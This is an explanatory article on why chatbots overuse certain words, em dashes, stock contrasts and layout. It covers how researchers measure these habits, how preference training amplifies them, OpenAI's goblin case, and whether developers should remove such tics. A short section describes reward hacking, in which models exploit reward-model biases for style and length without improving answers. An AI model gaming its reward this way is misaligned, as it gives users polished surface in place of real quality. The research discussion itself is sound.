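# Should post-training remove a language model's recognizable stylistic tics or preserve them?

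## What stylistic tics are and how they are measured

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use some words, phrases, constructions and punctuation marks far more often than comparable human writers do. These are called stylistic tics. A tic becomes a tell when a reader or a program treats it as evidence that a machine wrote the text.

Developers can make many tics stronger or weaker in training, but removing a tic that annoys readers can also remove a clue that a machine wrote the text. The phrase "rather than" is one example. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which two of the team labelled 1,000 uses of the phrase in research papers without knowing which years the papers came from. They found almost none of the uses from 2019 annoying, but about one in ten of those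 from 2026. Readers outside research also name the phrase as a mark of machine writing.

Some people would remove the tics even if that made machine writing harder to spot, and others would keep them to avoid this. A compromise is to remove the tics and add a watermark, which is a statistical pattern in the model's word choices that readers cannot see but anyone with the right key can test for.

### From base model to assistant

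A developer starts by training a base model, which learns only to predict the next piece of text from what came before. Given the opening of a news story, it continues the story, but it may follow a question with more questions rather than an answer, because its training text includes lists of questions.

Post-training is all the training after this that turns the base model into an assistant. Juzek, Ming and Hernandez (2026), in *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts*, describe the usual order. The developer first trains the model on example prompts paired with good answers, which is called instruction tuning or supervised fine-tuning. Training on preferences follows. Its classic form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people pick the better of two answers to the same prompt. The developer uses many such choices to train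 a reward model, a second model that scores any answer. The assistant then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some developers skip the reward model and train directly on the pairs, and often another language model picks the better answer.

Post-training produces many of the tics, though researchers disagree about how. In their studies, "instruction-tuned" and "instruct" often refer to the finished assistant, after any preference training.

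### Kinds of tic

The best-known tics are single words. After ChatGPT's release, researchers noticed a sudden rise of "delve" in academic writing, along with "intricate" and "furthermore".

Stock contrasts deny one thing to assert another. Dolan (2026), in *One of AI's most annoying writing habits has a 2,000-year-old history*, gives the example "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation." Classical rhetoric calls this figure epanorthosis, and people have always used it. The problem is that models use it often and it corrects little. *Not X, but When* (2026) gives some evidence on the second point from Mandarin. It sorted uses by function and found that a larger share of the models' contrasts reject an alternative that nothing in the context had raised.

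The em dash is the most famous punctuation tic. Liebergall (2026), in *Your shareholder letter sounds like ChatGPT wrote it*, quotes a Citizens Financial Group letter that combines it with a stock contrast: "Our ship is not just on the horizon—it is coming in". In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) asked twelve models for 1,000-word essays on everyday topics. GPT-4.1 used 10.62 em dashes per 1,000 words, and Meta's Llama models used none. Eight published human essays averaged 3.23 but ranged from 0.33 to 17.12, so GPT-4.1 used about three times as many as the human average but fewer than the human essay with the most. Whether a feature counts as a tic therefore depends on which human writers the model is compared with.

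Grammatical habits are harder to notice. One is adding a participle clause after the main verb. *Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart, Markey and colleagues, 2024) quotes a GPT-4o sentence about a wrestler who "dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows". Another is heavy use of nominalizations, which are nouns built from verbs or adjectives, as in "the implementation of the policy" where a person might write "when they tried the policy". *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (Clark, Martin and Mahowald, 2026) identifies two more habits in recent models, stacking nouns ("horror movie soundtrack generator") and giving lifeless subjects verbs that normally need a living one ("The whole conversation is eating its own tail").

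The last kind of tic is layout. A chatbot may answer a simple question with a heading, four bullet points and scattered bold type. In Freeburg's test, GPT-4.1 used about six such features per 1,000 words in an ordinary essay, and none when the prompt asked for plain paragraphs.

### Counting and comparing

Stylometry is the statistical study of writing style. Scholars used it on disputed authorship long before chatbots existed, and the same tools find tics.

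A fair count of stylistic tics compares machine and human writing on the same topics. Machine-written articles about diabetes will contain more "glucose" than human articles about football, regardless of style. Druck (2026), in *AI Tells*, a study by the marketing agency Graphite, compared 10,000 human articles with 90,000 articles that nine models wrote on the same topics. Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, instead asked models for expository essays on subjects such as remote work and compared them with a general collection of human documents. The models used headings at about 169 times the human rate on average. Much of that gap must come from the assignment, since most documents in a general collection are not structured essays.

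Raw counts also mislead when one side writes longer texts. Analysts therefore report uses per 1,000 words and divide one rate by the other:

usage ratio = model's uses per 1,000 words ÷ human writers' uses per 1,000 words

Suppose human writers produce 100,000 words on a set of topics and use "crucial" 20 times, or 0.2 times per 1,000 words. A model produces 150,000 words on the same topics and uses it 240 times, or 1.6 times per 1,000 words. The usage ratio is 1.6 ÷ 0.2 = 8. Dividing the raw counts would give 12, because the model wrote more words. A ratio of 1 means equal use, and a ratio below 1 means the model underuses the word.

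The ratio of model to human use is unstable when the human count is small. If human writers used a word only twice, one more use would cut the ratio by a third. A single unusual document can also make a word look like a tic. In Reinhart and colleagues' data, one base model used "Deborah" at 52 times the human rate, largely because one text repeated the name 308 times. Juzek and colleagues guard against this by taking a 50-word window from each text and recording only whether the word occurs there, so 308 repeats in one document would count at most once.

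A feature with a high ratio can still be rare. Druck found that Claude Opus 5 used the pattern "less like a … and more like" about 105 times as often as people did, but people hardly ever write it. Pew Research Center found that "it's not just X, it's Y" had nearly tripled across webpages since 2023 but was still fairly rare.

Counting errors can also distort these measurements. Zamaraeva and colleagues searched papers for "X, not Y" and found 0.049 matches per 1,000 words in 2019 and 0.201 in 2026, a fourfold rise. But only 38% of a sample of the 2019 matches were real contrasts, compared with 94% in 2026. Correcting for this makes the rise about tenfold. The problem is worse for em dashes, which digitized files can encode in different ways. For this reason, *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), an analysis of 44 years of papers from a conference on human-computer interaction, reports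 an em dash rate of zero from 1982 to 1990. The sudden jumps in the rate disappear when the analysis counts all the encodings together.

Each of these ratios describes a single feature. To compare two styles overall, an analyst can calculate every word's share of each collection and measure how much the two sets of shares differ. This measure, called a word-distribution distance, is zero when the shares are identical. *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Graphite measured a distance from human writing of 0.052 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.064 for its predecessor, Opus 5. These scores have no everyday unit and are meaningful only in comparison with each other. A model with a smaller distance can also still have many tics, and Graphite found more than 2,500 in Opus 5.5.

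An older measure is Burrows's Delta, from 2001. It takes the *n* most common words in a set of texts and converts each word's rate in each text into a *z*-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the average. The distance between texts A and B is the average gap:

Δ(A, B) = (1/*n*) × Σ |*z*ᵢ(A) − *z*ᵢ(B)|

The conversion keeps very frequent words such as "the" from outweighing the rest. In Scientific American's *Each AI Chatbot Has Its Own Distinctive Writing Style*, the linguist Karolina Rudnicka applied the method to hundreds of short texts about diabetes. A random tenth of the ChatGPT texts had a distance of 0.92 from the full ChatGPT set and 1.49 from the full Gemini set.

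### The Reinhart study

Reinhart and colleagues published the main academic measurement of these habits in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. They began with 12,000 human texts from academic articles, news, fiction, speech, blogs and scripts, and cut two consecutive chunks of about 500 words from each. They gave six models the first chunk and asked for 500 more words in the same style, tone and diction. They then compared each model's continuation with what the human author wrote next. This method controls for topic and genre, and gives the model a sample of the voice it should match. After the team removed refusals and unusable answers, 8,290 texts had continuations from all six models. The team used a second corpus from other sources as a check.

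The study used a list of 66 features that the linguist Douglas Biber developed to describe how language varies between situations. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, differed from the human authors most clearly in its grammar.

| Feature | Illustration | GPT-4o's usage ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Present participial clause | "She left, *slamming the door*" | 5.3 |
| "That" clause as subject | "*That he lied* is clear" | 2.6 |
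| Nominalization | "development", "robustness" | 2.1 |
| Phrasal coordination | "bread and butter" | 1.9 |
| Passive with no agent | "The door was opened" | about 0.5 |

The ratios were far higher for some words, at 162 for "camaraderie" and 155 for "tapestry". "Tapestry" appeared in 23% of GPT-4o's outputs, so its high ratio was not due to a few documents. These words would be unremarkable in some novels, but GPT-4o also used them in news reports and academic prose.

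The most useful comparison here is between base models and assistants. Meta publishes its Llama 3 models in both forms, and Reinhart and colleagues tested both at two sizes. The base models used most grammatical features at close to human rates, while the instruction-tuned versions strayed much further from those rates, toward the same dense, noun-heavy style as GPT-4o. Size made little difference. A simple statistical classifier distinguished the base models' texts from human ones only about 75% of the time, and did much better with every instruction-tuned model.

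Mahapatra compared four pairs of base and instruction-tuned models and reached the opposite conclusion, because no pair differed significantly. The test was weak, though, because the 24 features varied so widely that even a rise in the average usage ratio from 8 to 105 in one pair was not significant. The average also rose in two of the other pairs. Clark and colleagues agree with Reinhart about newer models. They translated machine-written sentences into Japanese and back, which keeps the meaning but flattens the style, and checked which features disappeared. In the Olmo family, translation had a larger effect on rare word combinations for the instruct model than for the base model, and the largest effect for the model trained for reasoning.

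The study covers only English and models from 2024. It cannot separate the effects of instruction tuning from those of RLHF, because its "instruct" models had been through all of post-training. According to WHYY's *How not to be mistaken for a chatbot*, it also left out punctuation and layout. Reinhart says in the same piece that some of the patterns have since shrunk or disappeared in newer versions of ChatGPT. The figures in the table describe GPT-4o and can't be assumed to hold for a current model.

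### Tics, sameness and authorship

Arguments about "AI style" often run together three things that need different evidence.

Whether a phrase is a tic in a single text depends on how the text reads. An ordinary phrase such as "rather than" may exasperate a reviewer when it appears thirty times in a paper. Readers' tastes also differ. Zamaraeva's two annotators seldom agreed on which uses were annoying, although about half of the 2026 papers contained at least one that annoyed each of them.

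Sameness shows only when many texts are compared. If a chatbot opens every condolence letter with the same graceful sentence, each letter can still read well on its own. The usual term for the opposite of sameness is output diversity, meaning how much a model's answers differ in wording or content. Averages can hide a lack of diversity. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), point out that human texts vary a good deal among themselves, so machine texts that vary much less also fail as imitations. People who write with a model's help can also start to write more alike. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) summarizes an analysis of more than 880,000 texts in which language models made writing styles more similar but left the overall meaning unchanged.

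Evidence of authorship indicates where a text came from, in particular whether a machine wrote it and which one. Such evidence need not bother any reader. Hardly anyone notices function words, such as "of" and "the", but the CHI analysis found that they carry as much of the signal of recent change as content words do. Underusing a feature can also be evidence. By Druck's count, GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 OpenAI model, uses em dashes 88% less often than people did before ChatGPT. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Study Shows Large Language Models Have Distinctive Styles* reports that researchers there could name the model behind a text with 97% accuracy from characteristic word choices.

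A detector is a program that classifies texts as human or machine-written by their style. Its most harmful mistake is the false positive, in which it attributes a human's text to a machine. Readers also make this mistake without a detector. WHYY interviewed Jenny Campbell, a deaf woman who writes careful, well-organized replies on Reddit and has had to defend herself against roughly a dozen accusations of using AI in five months. She has stopped using em dashes and now adds errors to her writing on purpose.

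## How post-training produces the tics

Training on preferences can turn raters' slight liking for a word into a habit of the model, even if the raters don't notice their preference and the developer doesn't intend the result. A short calculation shows how this can happen, and OpenAI has traced one case in its own models.

### From a slight preference to a habit

Suppose raters compare pairs of answers, and the ones containing "nuanced" win slightly more than half the time. Their choices then contain a slight preference for the word, even if no rater was thinking about it.

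The developer next trains a reward model to predict the choices. Reward models usually rest on the Bradley–Terry model, as *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) explains. This formula from 1952 turns two scores into the probability that one answer beats the other:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two answers, and exp is the exponential function. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 0.2 gives about 55%. So if answers with a tic win 55 of every 100 otherwise even comparisons, the tic adds about 0.2 to the reward.

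The last step trains the assistant to write answers that earn high rewards. With no restraint, the assistant would drift toward strange texts that happen to score well. Developers therefore charge a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, which is usually the model as it stood after instruction tuning. (A policy, in this sense, is a model's set of probabilities for all the answers it could give.) Training looks for the policy π that maximizes

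average reward − β × KL(π, π_ref)

The KL divergence is the average of log(π / π_ref) over the new policy's answers. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they separate, and β sets the price of separation. At the best policy, shifting a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing. For that to hold, r − β log(π / π_ref) must be the same for every answer, and solving for π gives the standard result:

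π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

In this formula, x is the prompt, y is one possible answer, and r(x, y) is the reward for that answer. The reference model gives the answer with probability π_ref(y | x), and the best policy gives it with probability π_opt(y | x). Z(x) is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities add up to one, so π_opt(y | x) is proportional to π_ref(y | x) times exp(r(x, y)/β).

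Suppose a tic appears in 1% of the reference model's answers and adds 0.2 to an answer's reward, which corresponds to raters preferring answers with the tic by 55 to 45. If answers with and without the tic are otherwise equally good and β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of seeing the tic by exp(0.2 / 0.1), or about 7.4. The odds rise from 1 to 99, or 0.0101, to about 0.0746, so the tic now appears in about 7% of answers. If β is 0.05, the odds grow by a factor of about 55, and the tic appears in about 36% of answers.

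Real training stops short of this optimum, so the figures show a tendency rather than a forecast. The reward only scales the probability that the reference model already gives each answer, so an answer that model would never give stays at zero, however high its reward. A tic therefore needs both a source in earlier training and a reward, and disputes about where tics come from are mostly about which matters more. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the common method that trains on the pairs without a separate reward model, aims at the same optimum.

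### What reward models favour

Reward models give higher scores for surface features. *Debiasing Reward Models* lists length and exclamation marks, such as the one in an opening "Sure!", among the known biases. Exploiting such biases to raise the score without improving the answer is a form of reward hacking. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) names writing style, especially length, as the most common target of reward hacking.

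*Not X, but When* tested whether reward models favour one stylistic tic, the Mandarin version of "not X, but Y". It took answers containing the contrast and reordered it as "Y, not X", which keeps the content. Among pairs that a separate model had given identical quality scores, three of the five reward models scored the original order higher 73% to 78% of the time, excluding ties. Across the contrasts that the context did not call for, a fourth reward model weakly favoured the original order and the fifth favoured the reordered version.

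The study also used two language models as judges, since models often replace human raters. Claude Sonnet 5.5 preferred answers with an unneeded contrast to the same answers without it, and GPT-6.1 showed a slight preference for them too. Neither judge favored the contrast more when the context called for it. One judge called a sentence about Lionel Messi's World Cup title "slightly odd logically" but chose it anyway because it read "smoothly and passionately".

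A reward model can also pass one chatbot's style on to another. Public collections of preference data contain many answers from a few model families, including Llama, Qwen and Gemma. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that some reward models score answers higher the more closely they resemble the output of one of these families, and suggested that the reward models may be rewarding a familiar style.

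### Juzek and Ward on overused words

Juzek and Ward (2025) made the best-known attempt to connect human raters with particular words, in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*. They first looked for words that become more common during post-training. They took 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020, before chatbots were widely used, and cut each in half. The base and instruction-tuned versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 3B then continued the first halves, each generating more than two million words.

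| Word | Base model, uses per million words | Instruction-tuned model, uses per million words |
|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 |
| radar | 0.6 | 16.4 |

The largest percentage increases are unreliable. "Nuanced" rose by more than 8,300%, but the base model had used it only once or twice, a rate of 0.6 per million. "Radar" is on the list because several of the abstracts were about radar and only the tuned model kept to the subject. The overall pattern is much more reliable. The tuned model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and 813 of them significantly more often than the human authors did in the real second halves. The list also includes 28 of 32 words that earlier research had named as typical of chatbots.

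This comparison cannot isolate the effect of training on preferences, because the tuned Llama had also been instruction-tuned. Juzek and Ward therefore tested whether people like the words. They had the tuned model write hundreds of versions of the same abstracts and removed any that contained notorious words such as "realm". They then chose 30 pairs of about equal length, each with one version that had many of the words on their list and one that had few. They recruited 400 participants from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, because AI companies often hire raters in Africa and Asia. Ninety percent of the participants were in Africa. They excluded nearly half of the participants, mostly for failing attention checks, and kept 4,039 ratings.

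Participants chose the version with more of the listed words 52.4% of the time. By a simple test, a result this far from 50% would occur less than 1% of the time if raters had no preference. But that test treats every rating as independent, although each person rated up to 20 pairs and everyone saw the same small set. Juzek and Ward also report a regression that allows for this, but its significance test compares the average preference with zero instead of the 50% expected by chance. The regression's figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so 52.4% is only about 1.5 standard errors above chance. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that raters in general prefer these words.

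Even a preference this slight could matter. If a reward model learned it exactly, the reward gap would be about 0.1, which at β = 0.1 would multiply the odds by about 2.6. This is much less than the 29-fold rise in "underscore", so either training optimized more strongly than this estimate assumes or another part of post-training contributed to the rise.

The experiment also covers only one model family and one kind of English text, and participants may have liked something else about the versions with more of the listed words. The preference reversed when those versions used "nuanced". They won only 46.6% of those pairs, compared with 54.5% of the others. Juzek and Ward noticed this only afterwards, and suggest that the word may have stood out and put people off.

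The experiment also does not explain why raters would favour such words. Juzek and Ward say that follow-up research has not supported the popular theory that "delve" is more common in the English of the African countries where many raters live. Age may be a factor, since raters tend to be young and most of the overused words were already becoming more popular before chatbots. People who skim an unfamiliar text may also take a scholarly word as a sign of quality, in which case anyone doing the job would reward the same words.

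### OpenAI's goblins

Outside researchers can't see the rewards that shape commercial models. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives the clearest view of them, explaining how the company's models came to fill their metaphors with goblins.

The first signs came in November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked OpenAI to include the word "goblin" in the check. Its use in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release, and the use of "gremlin" had risen by 52%. OpenAI was not alarmed at the time.

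The increase was much larger with GPT-5.4, and this time it was concentrated in one of the personalities that users could choose for ChatGPT. This personality, "Nerdy", was instructed to use playful language and appreciate the world's strangeness. It produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so its responses mentioned them at about 78 times the rate of all the others. PC Gamer reports that between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 mentions rose by 3,881% under Nerdy and by 737% under another personality, Quirky, but fell under Efficient and Professional.

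The instructions explained part of this, but the habit had grown from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training was also a cause. It used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers the model had produced during reinforcement learning, matching those that mentioned goblins or gremlins with others for the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It scored the answers with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. OpenAI does not report how much higher those scores were.

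Goblins also appeared in answers when nobody had asked for a nerdy assistant. OpenAI tracked goblin mentions during training, both with and without the Nerdy instructions, and they rose by nearly the same proportion in each case. The formula above does not predict this. It treats each prompt separately, so a reward given only under Nerdy should leave answers to other prompts unchanged. But a real model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training that changes its answers to one prompt can change its answers to others.

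The habit then also spread through supervised fine-tuning, because developers often reuse a model's own answers as training examples. Some of the playful answers that scored well mentioned goblins, and training on them taught the model to mention goblins more often. When OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, it found many examples with goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, but most mentions of frogs were justified.

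OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of goblins fell. It also removed the reward that favoured mentions of creatures and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. That model never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex as a stopgap, and Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* lists the creatures the instruction bans, including pigeons. OpenAI also published a command that removes the ban.

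This is stronger evidence than a comparison of finished models, because OpenAI could examine the reward and track the habit's growth. However, OpenAI is describing its own product and does not give the underlying counts. It also does not report retraining a model with only the Nerdy reward removed, which would have shown how much of the rise that reward caused. Goblins are also an easy case, since an odd noun is simple to search for and one reward clearly favoured it.

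### Where the em dash comes from

No developer has published a similar investigation of the em dash, and the existing explanations are more speculative. According to some of them, the tic comes from the text that base models learn from.

In *Why do AI models use so many em-dashes?*, Goedecke suggests that models learned the habit from old books. GPT-3.5 did not overuse em dashes, while GPT-4o used about ten times as many. Between the two, AI companies began scanning printed books for better training text. Court filings show that Anthropic started in February 2024, and Goedecke assumes that OpenAI did something similar. Many of these books may date from the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, when writers used more dashes.

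Old books could have raised the rate of dashes a little, but something else must account for most of the increase. By the estimate that Goedecke cites, dashes peaked around 1860 at about 3.5 per 1,000 words, compared with 2.5 to 2.75 in recent English. A model that punctuated like a book from 1860 would still use only about a third of the 10.62 that Freeburg measured for GPT-4.1. Goedecke calls the theory largely speculation and also wonders why a model that learned its punctuation from old books does not sound more like *Moby-Dick*.

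Freeburg instead blames Markdown, a way of formatting plain text that much of the technical writing on the web uses. In Markdown, a number sign makes a heading and a hyphen starts a bullet point. Freeburg suggests that models learn from it to break text into units separated by dashes. If a prompt asks for plain prose, the model drops the headings and bullets but can keep the em dash because it is also ordinary punctuation.

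To test this, Freeburg asked for essays with and without an instruction to avoid Markdown. The instruction removed nearly all headings, bullets and bold type from every model's essays, but its effect on em dashes varied. GPT-4.1 still used 9.10 per 1,000 words, while Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 9.09 to 0.19 and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 3.53 to zero. In a second test, GPT-4.1 used 3.86 per 1,000 words even when the prompt banned em dashes.

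Claude's result supports a link between layout and dashes, since an instruction about layout removed both. But Freeburg also counts the dashes that remained in GPT-4.1 as support, and a theory that fits both outcomes is hard to test. Freeburg concedes this, because the theory can explain a high dash rate as post-training amplifying the Markdown habit and a low rate as post-training suppressing it.

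There is little evidence from base models. In Freeburg's test, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B produced four em dashes in 8,186 words, well below the average for the human essays. This shows that the base model could produce em dashes, but not that it tended to overuse them. The instruction-tuned version produced none, so post-training removed the em dash in this family. No comparable test exists for a family in which post-training increased em dash use, because the companies whose models use the most dashes don't publish the base versions.

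Raters' tastes are another possible cause. Goedecke checked whether raters were rewarding the punctuation of their own English, and found only 0.22 em dashes per 1,000 words in a collection of Nigerian texts, about a tenth of the general rate. That counts against the dialect theory, although people can like a mark they seldom use. Goedecke also mentions an interview clip in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, says the company added more em dashes because people liked them. If that recollection is right, it is the most direct evidence available about the cause.

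Em dash rates also change quickly between versions. In Freeburg's test, GPT-5.4 used 1.43 em dashes per 1,000 words, about an eighth of GPT-4.1's rate. A change in post-training explains such a drop more easily than the removal of old books or Markdown from the training text. So post-training probably determines how often a model uses the em dash, wherever the model first learned it.

### Habits already present in base models

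Mahapatra makes a broader challenge, using four pairs of models to argue that post-training does not cause the recognizable AI style at all. The table gives each model's usage ratio, averaged over 24 features such as headings, em dashes and "delve into". The last column gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if post-training had no effect.

| Model family | Base model | Instruction-tuned model | Probability |
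|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 8.1 | 104.6 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.0 | 10.9 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4 | 10.6 | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.9 | 7.0 | 0.46 |

The average more than doubled in three of the four pairs. The test found no difference between the two versions, but it was too weak to rule out a real one.

The averages depend heavily on single features. The tuned OLMo model used headings at about 2,100 times the rate in the human collection, where they hardly ever occur, and this accounts for more than 80% of its average. In the only pair that points the other way, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B used "delve into" at 178 times the human rate, which accounts for more than half of its average. The Mistral pair also compares different releases, version 0.3 of the base model and version 0.2 of the tuned one.

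Mahapatra gives two reasons for the style. People mostly ask chatbots for explanations, and explanatory texts have more headings and lists than other writing does. Also, once a text has one heading, another becomes more likely. Both reasons are plausible for layout, but they explain less about why a tuned model uses "underscore" more than its base version does when both continue the same medical abstracts, as in Juzek and Ward's comparison.

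Mahapatra also tried to fix the problem before post-training, by training small models from scratch with a bonus for spreading their predictions over more words. The strongest bonus cut "landscape" from 19 times the human rate to 3.4 times, but numbered lists became more common. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts new text, also rose from 48 to 787, so the model was too damaged to be more than weak evidence about what causes tics in a working chatbot.

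*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) gives better evidence that base models already lean toward some habits. Parikh asked 105 models for one-word answers to prompts such as "Name a tree", and most of them kept choosing the same words. From a short list of the models' most popular answers in each category, base models ranked the overall favourite first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. Post-training made the models give these answers far more often, but in many categories the preference already existed.

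Recent base models may also pick up tics that post-training gave to earlier chatbots, because they learn from a web that contains a great deal of machine-written text. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, davinci-002, an old OpenAI base model, was the last model in the comparison whose training text did not include the output of earlier language models. The paper suggests this is one reason it imitated human style so well. A tic in a new base model therefore did not necessarily begin with human writing.

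### How much post-training explains

In the open models that researchers have compared closely, post-training explains most of the difference between how models and people use words and grammar. Reinhart and colleagues' comparison of Llama models shows this for grammar, and Juzek and Ward's suggests the same for vocabulary. The evidence on layout is weaker, because part of the difference comes from the kind of text people ask for. The evidence on the em dash is somewhere in between. There are good signs that post-training determines how often models use it, but researchers haven't settled where the habit began.

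It is less clear which stage of post-training is responsible. Preference training is the usual explanation, but instruction tuning matters at least as much in some cases. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) calls RLHF probably the decisive source of "not X but Y", ahead of the marketing copy in the training text, but infers this from studies of single words. *Not X, but When* tracked the Mandarin form of this contrast through the training of five open model families. It became more common after instruction tuning in all five, and rose again after DPO in both families with a DPO version. In the preference data for those two families, the winning answers were also 15% and 27% more likely than the losing ones to contain it.

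Parikh's results point more strongly to instruction tuning. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the largest model he followed through every stage, the share of answers matching the overall favourite rose from 23% in the base model to 54% after instruction tuning, then only to 57% by the end. Part of the first rise came from the model learning to answer questions. When asked to pick any word, the base model never chose "serendipity", the favourite across all 105 models. After instruction tuning, it chose the word 14% of the time. DPO then lowered this to 7%, and a final stage of reinforcement learning to 2%. These one-word answers may not be a good guide to style in longer texts, but they show that later training can weaken a habit that instruction tuning introduced.

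The open models are also an imperfect stand-in for commercial ones. Ten of the twelve open versions in the Mandarin study used the contrast less than the human writers did, while the five commercial models used it 2.5 to 9.2 times as often. Whatever raises the rate that much seems to be absent or much weaker in the open models' training. Outside researchers have no access to the base versions of the main commercial models, so apart from the goblins, the evidence that commercial post-training produces the tics is mostly by analogy with open models.

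A controlled experiment could settle much of this. *Not X, but When* proposes starting from one instruction-tuned model, editing the contrast in or out of the preference pairs, and repeating the training several times with everything else unchanged. The preference data would be the cause if the tic became more or less common with the edits, but an earlier stage would be if the tic appeared regardless of them.

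## The case for removing the tics

If post-training produces most of the tics, developers can also train them out. Supporters of doing so argue that the tics are accidents of training that nobody would choose, and that they waste readers' attention. They also argue that because one model writes for a huge number of people, its habits spread through public writing and make it more uniform, and people who already wrote that way now look as if they used a chatbot. Supporters accept that readers would lose a clue to where a text came from, but they think a clue that exists only because a product has a fault is a poor way to establish that.

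### Testing the premises

OpenAI's goblins fit well with the claim that tics are accidental. If Sam Altman is right that OpenAI added more em dashes because users liked them, that tic was deliberate. But in the same answer, quoted in 99% Invisible's *The Em Dash*, he also said, "Now I think we have too many."

Supporters of removal can answer that nobody chose the overall rate of em dashes. Chambers points out in *Dash It All! Is AI Em Dash Addiction Real?* that raters judge one response at a time, and that an em dash is good punctuation in any single response. Someone who likes a dash in one answer may not want several in every answer. High rates are also avoidable. Chambers sent five short prompts to each of 27 models. Palmyra X4, from the company Writer, used no em dashes, while its successor X5 used about 22 per 1,000 words. Five paragraphs per model is a small sample, but that gap is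 too large to attribute to chance.

Some tics burden readers more than others. "Crucial" takes no longer to read than "important", but reading padding and decoding metaphors take time. On slhck.info (2026), a Claude user describes a worse habit. When Claude edits a document, it refutes claims that the document never explained, under labels such as "What holds up" and "What was wrong", so the reader gets a defence of the model's reasoning and little information.

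Some of the wasted time has nothing to do with style, though. *Model Style Is So Cringe*, an essay by a teacher, quotes the researcher Arvind Narayanan, who finds the syntax of AI text only "mildly annoying". He loses time to hollow writing, which is polished but has ordinary ideas. A model without any tics could still produce hollow writing, and readers might take longer to notice it.

The claim about public writing depends on scale, because a chatbot's pet phrase spreads through everyone who writes with its help, while a columnist's reaches only one readership. In September 2025, Altman said that the parts of Twitter and Reddit devoted to AI had come to feel "very fake" within a year or two (Fortune, 2025). The analysis of 880,000 texts mentioned earlier supports the claim that models make writing styles more alike. But if every chatbot switched to the same plain prose, people would copy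 that instead, so removing the tics would not necessarily bring variety back.

The harm to human writers is easier to show. Miranda (2026), in *The Em Dash Is Only an AI Fingerprint If You Didn't Already*, describes repeatedly hearing that posts with em dashes sound like AI. Miranda learned to use the dash from William Zinsser's *On Writing Well*, bought years before ChatGPT. In *Model Style Is So Cringe*, one student advises another to use fewer dashes because "you don't want to get clocked". The problem is harder for some international students, who answer their teacher's warnings about chatbot phrasing by saying that this is how they learned to write academic English.

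If models stopped overusing these features, readers would in time stop holding them against people who use them. That has begun to happen with the em dash. Druck found that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both use it much less than people did before ChatGPT, so a reader who still treats it as a tell is relying on the habits of other models. Miranda proposes a remedy that doesn't depend on developers, in which suspicious readers compare a text with the author's earlier writing and then look at the thinking in it.

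The same turnover supports the last premise, that provenance should not depend on a defect. The phrase "is genuinely" was 26 times as common in Opus 5 as in Opus 5.5, while "can help you" was eight times as common in the newer model. Anyone who identifies machine text by such phrases has to learn new ones with every release, and the developer can remove any of them without notice.

### What developers ask of their models

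Model developers already try to remove many tics, usually justifying this as a convenience to readers. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025 version), its public description of how its models should behave, tells the assistant to avoid "purple prose", hyperbole and clichés that add no clarity. It also discourages redundant text, which "wastes the users' time" and costs money for developers who use the models, since they generally pay by the token (a word or piece of a word).

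In one of the examples, a user asks why the planets keep circling the sun. OpenAI rejects an answer in which gravity has "meticulously choreographed" the orbits into an elliptical dance, because it "overshoots fascination". The approved answer is plainer, but it has an em dash in its first sentence. The rule against purple prose is also only a guideline, which context can override, so a user who wants purple prose can have it.

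OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* show the company correcting particular habits during 2026:

| Date | Model | Change in style |
|---|---|---|
| 10 February | GPT-5.2 Instant | More measured tone, with the most important information first |
| 3 March | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer caveats and less "overly declarative phrasing" |
| 16 March | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer teasers such as "You'll never believe…" |
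| 28 May | GPT-5.5 Instant | Fewer overly long or bullet-heavy answers |

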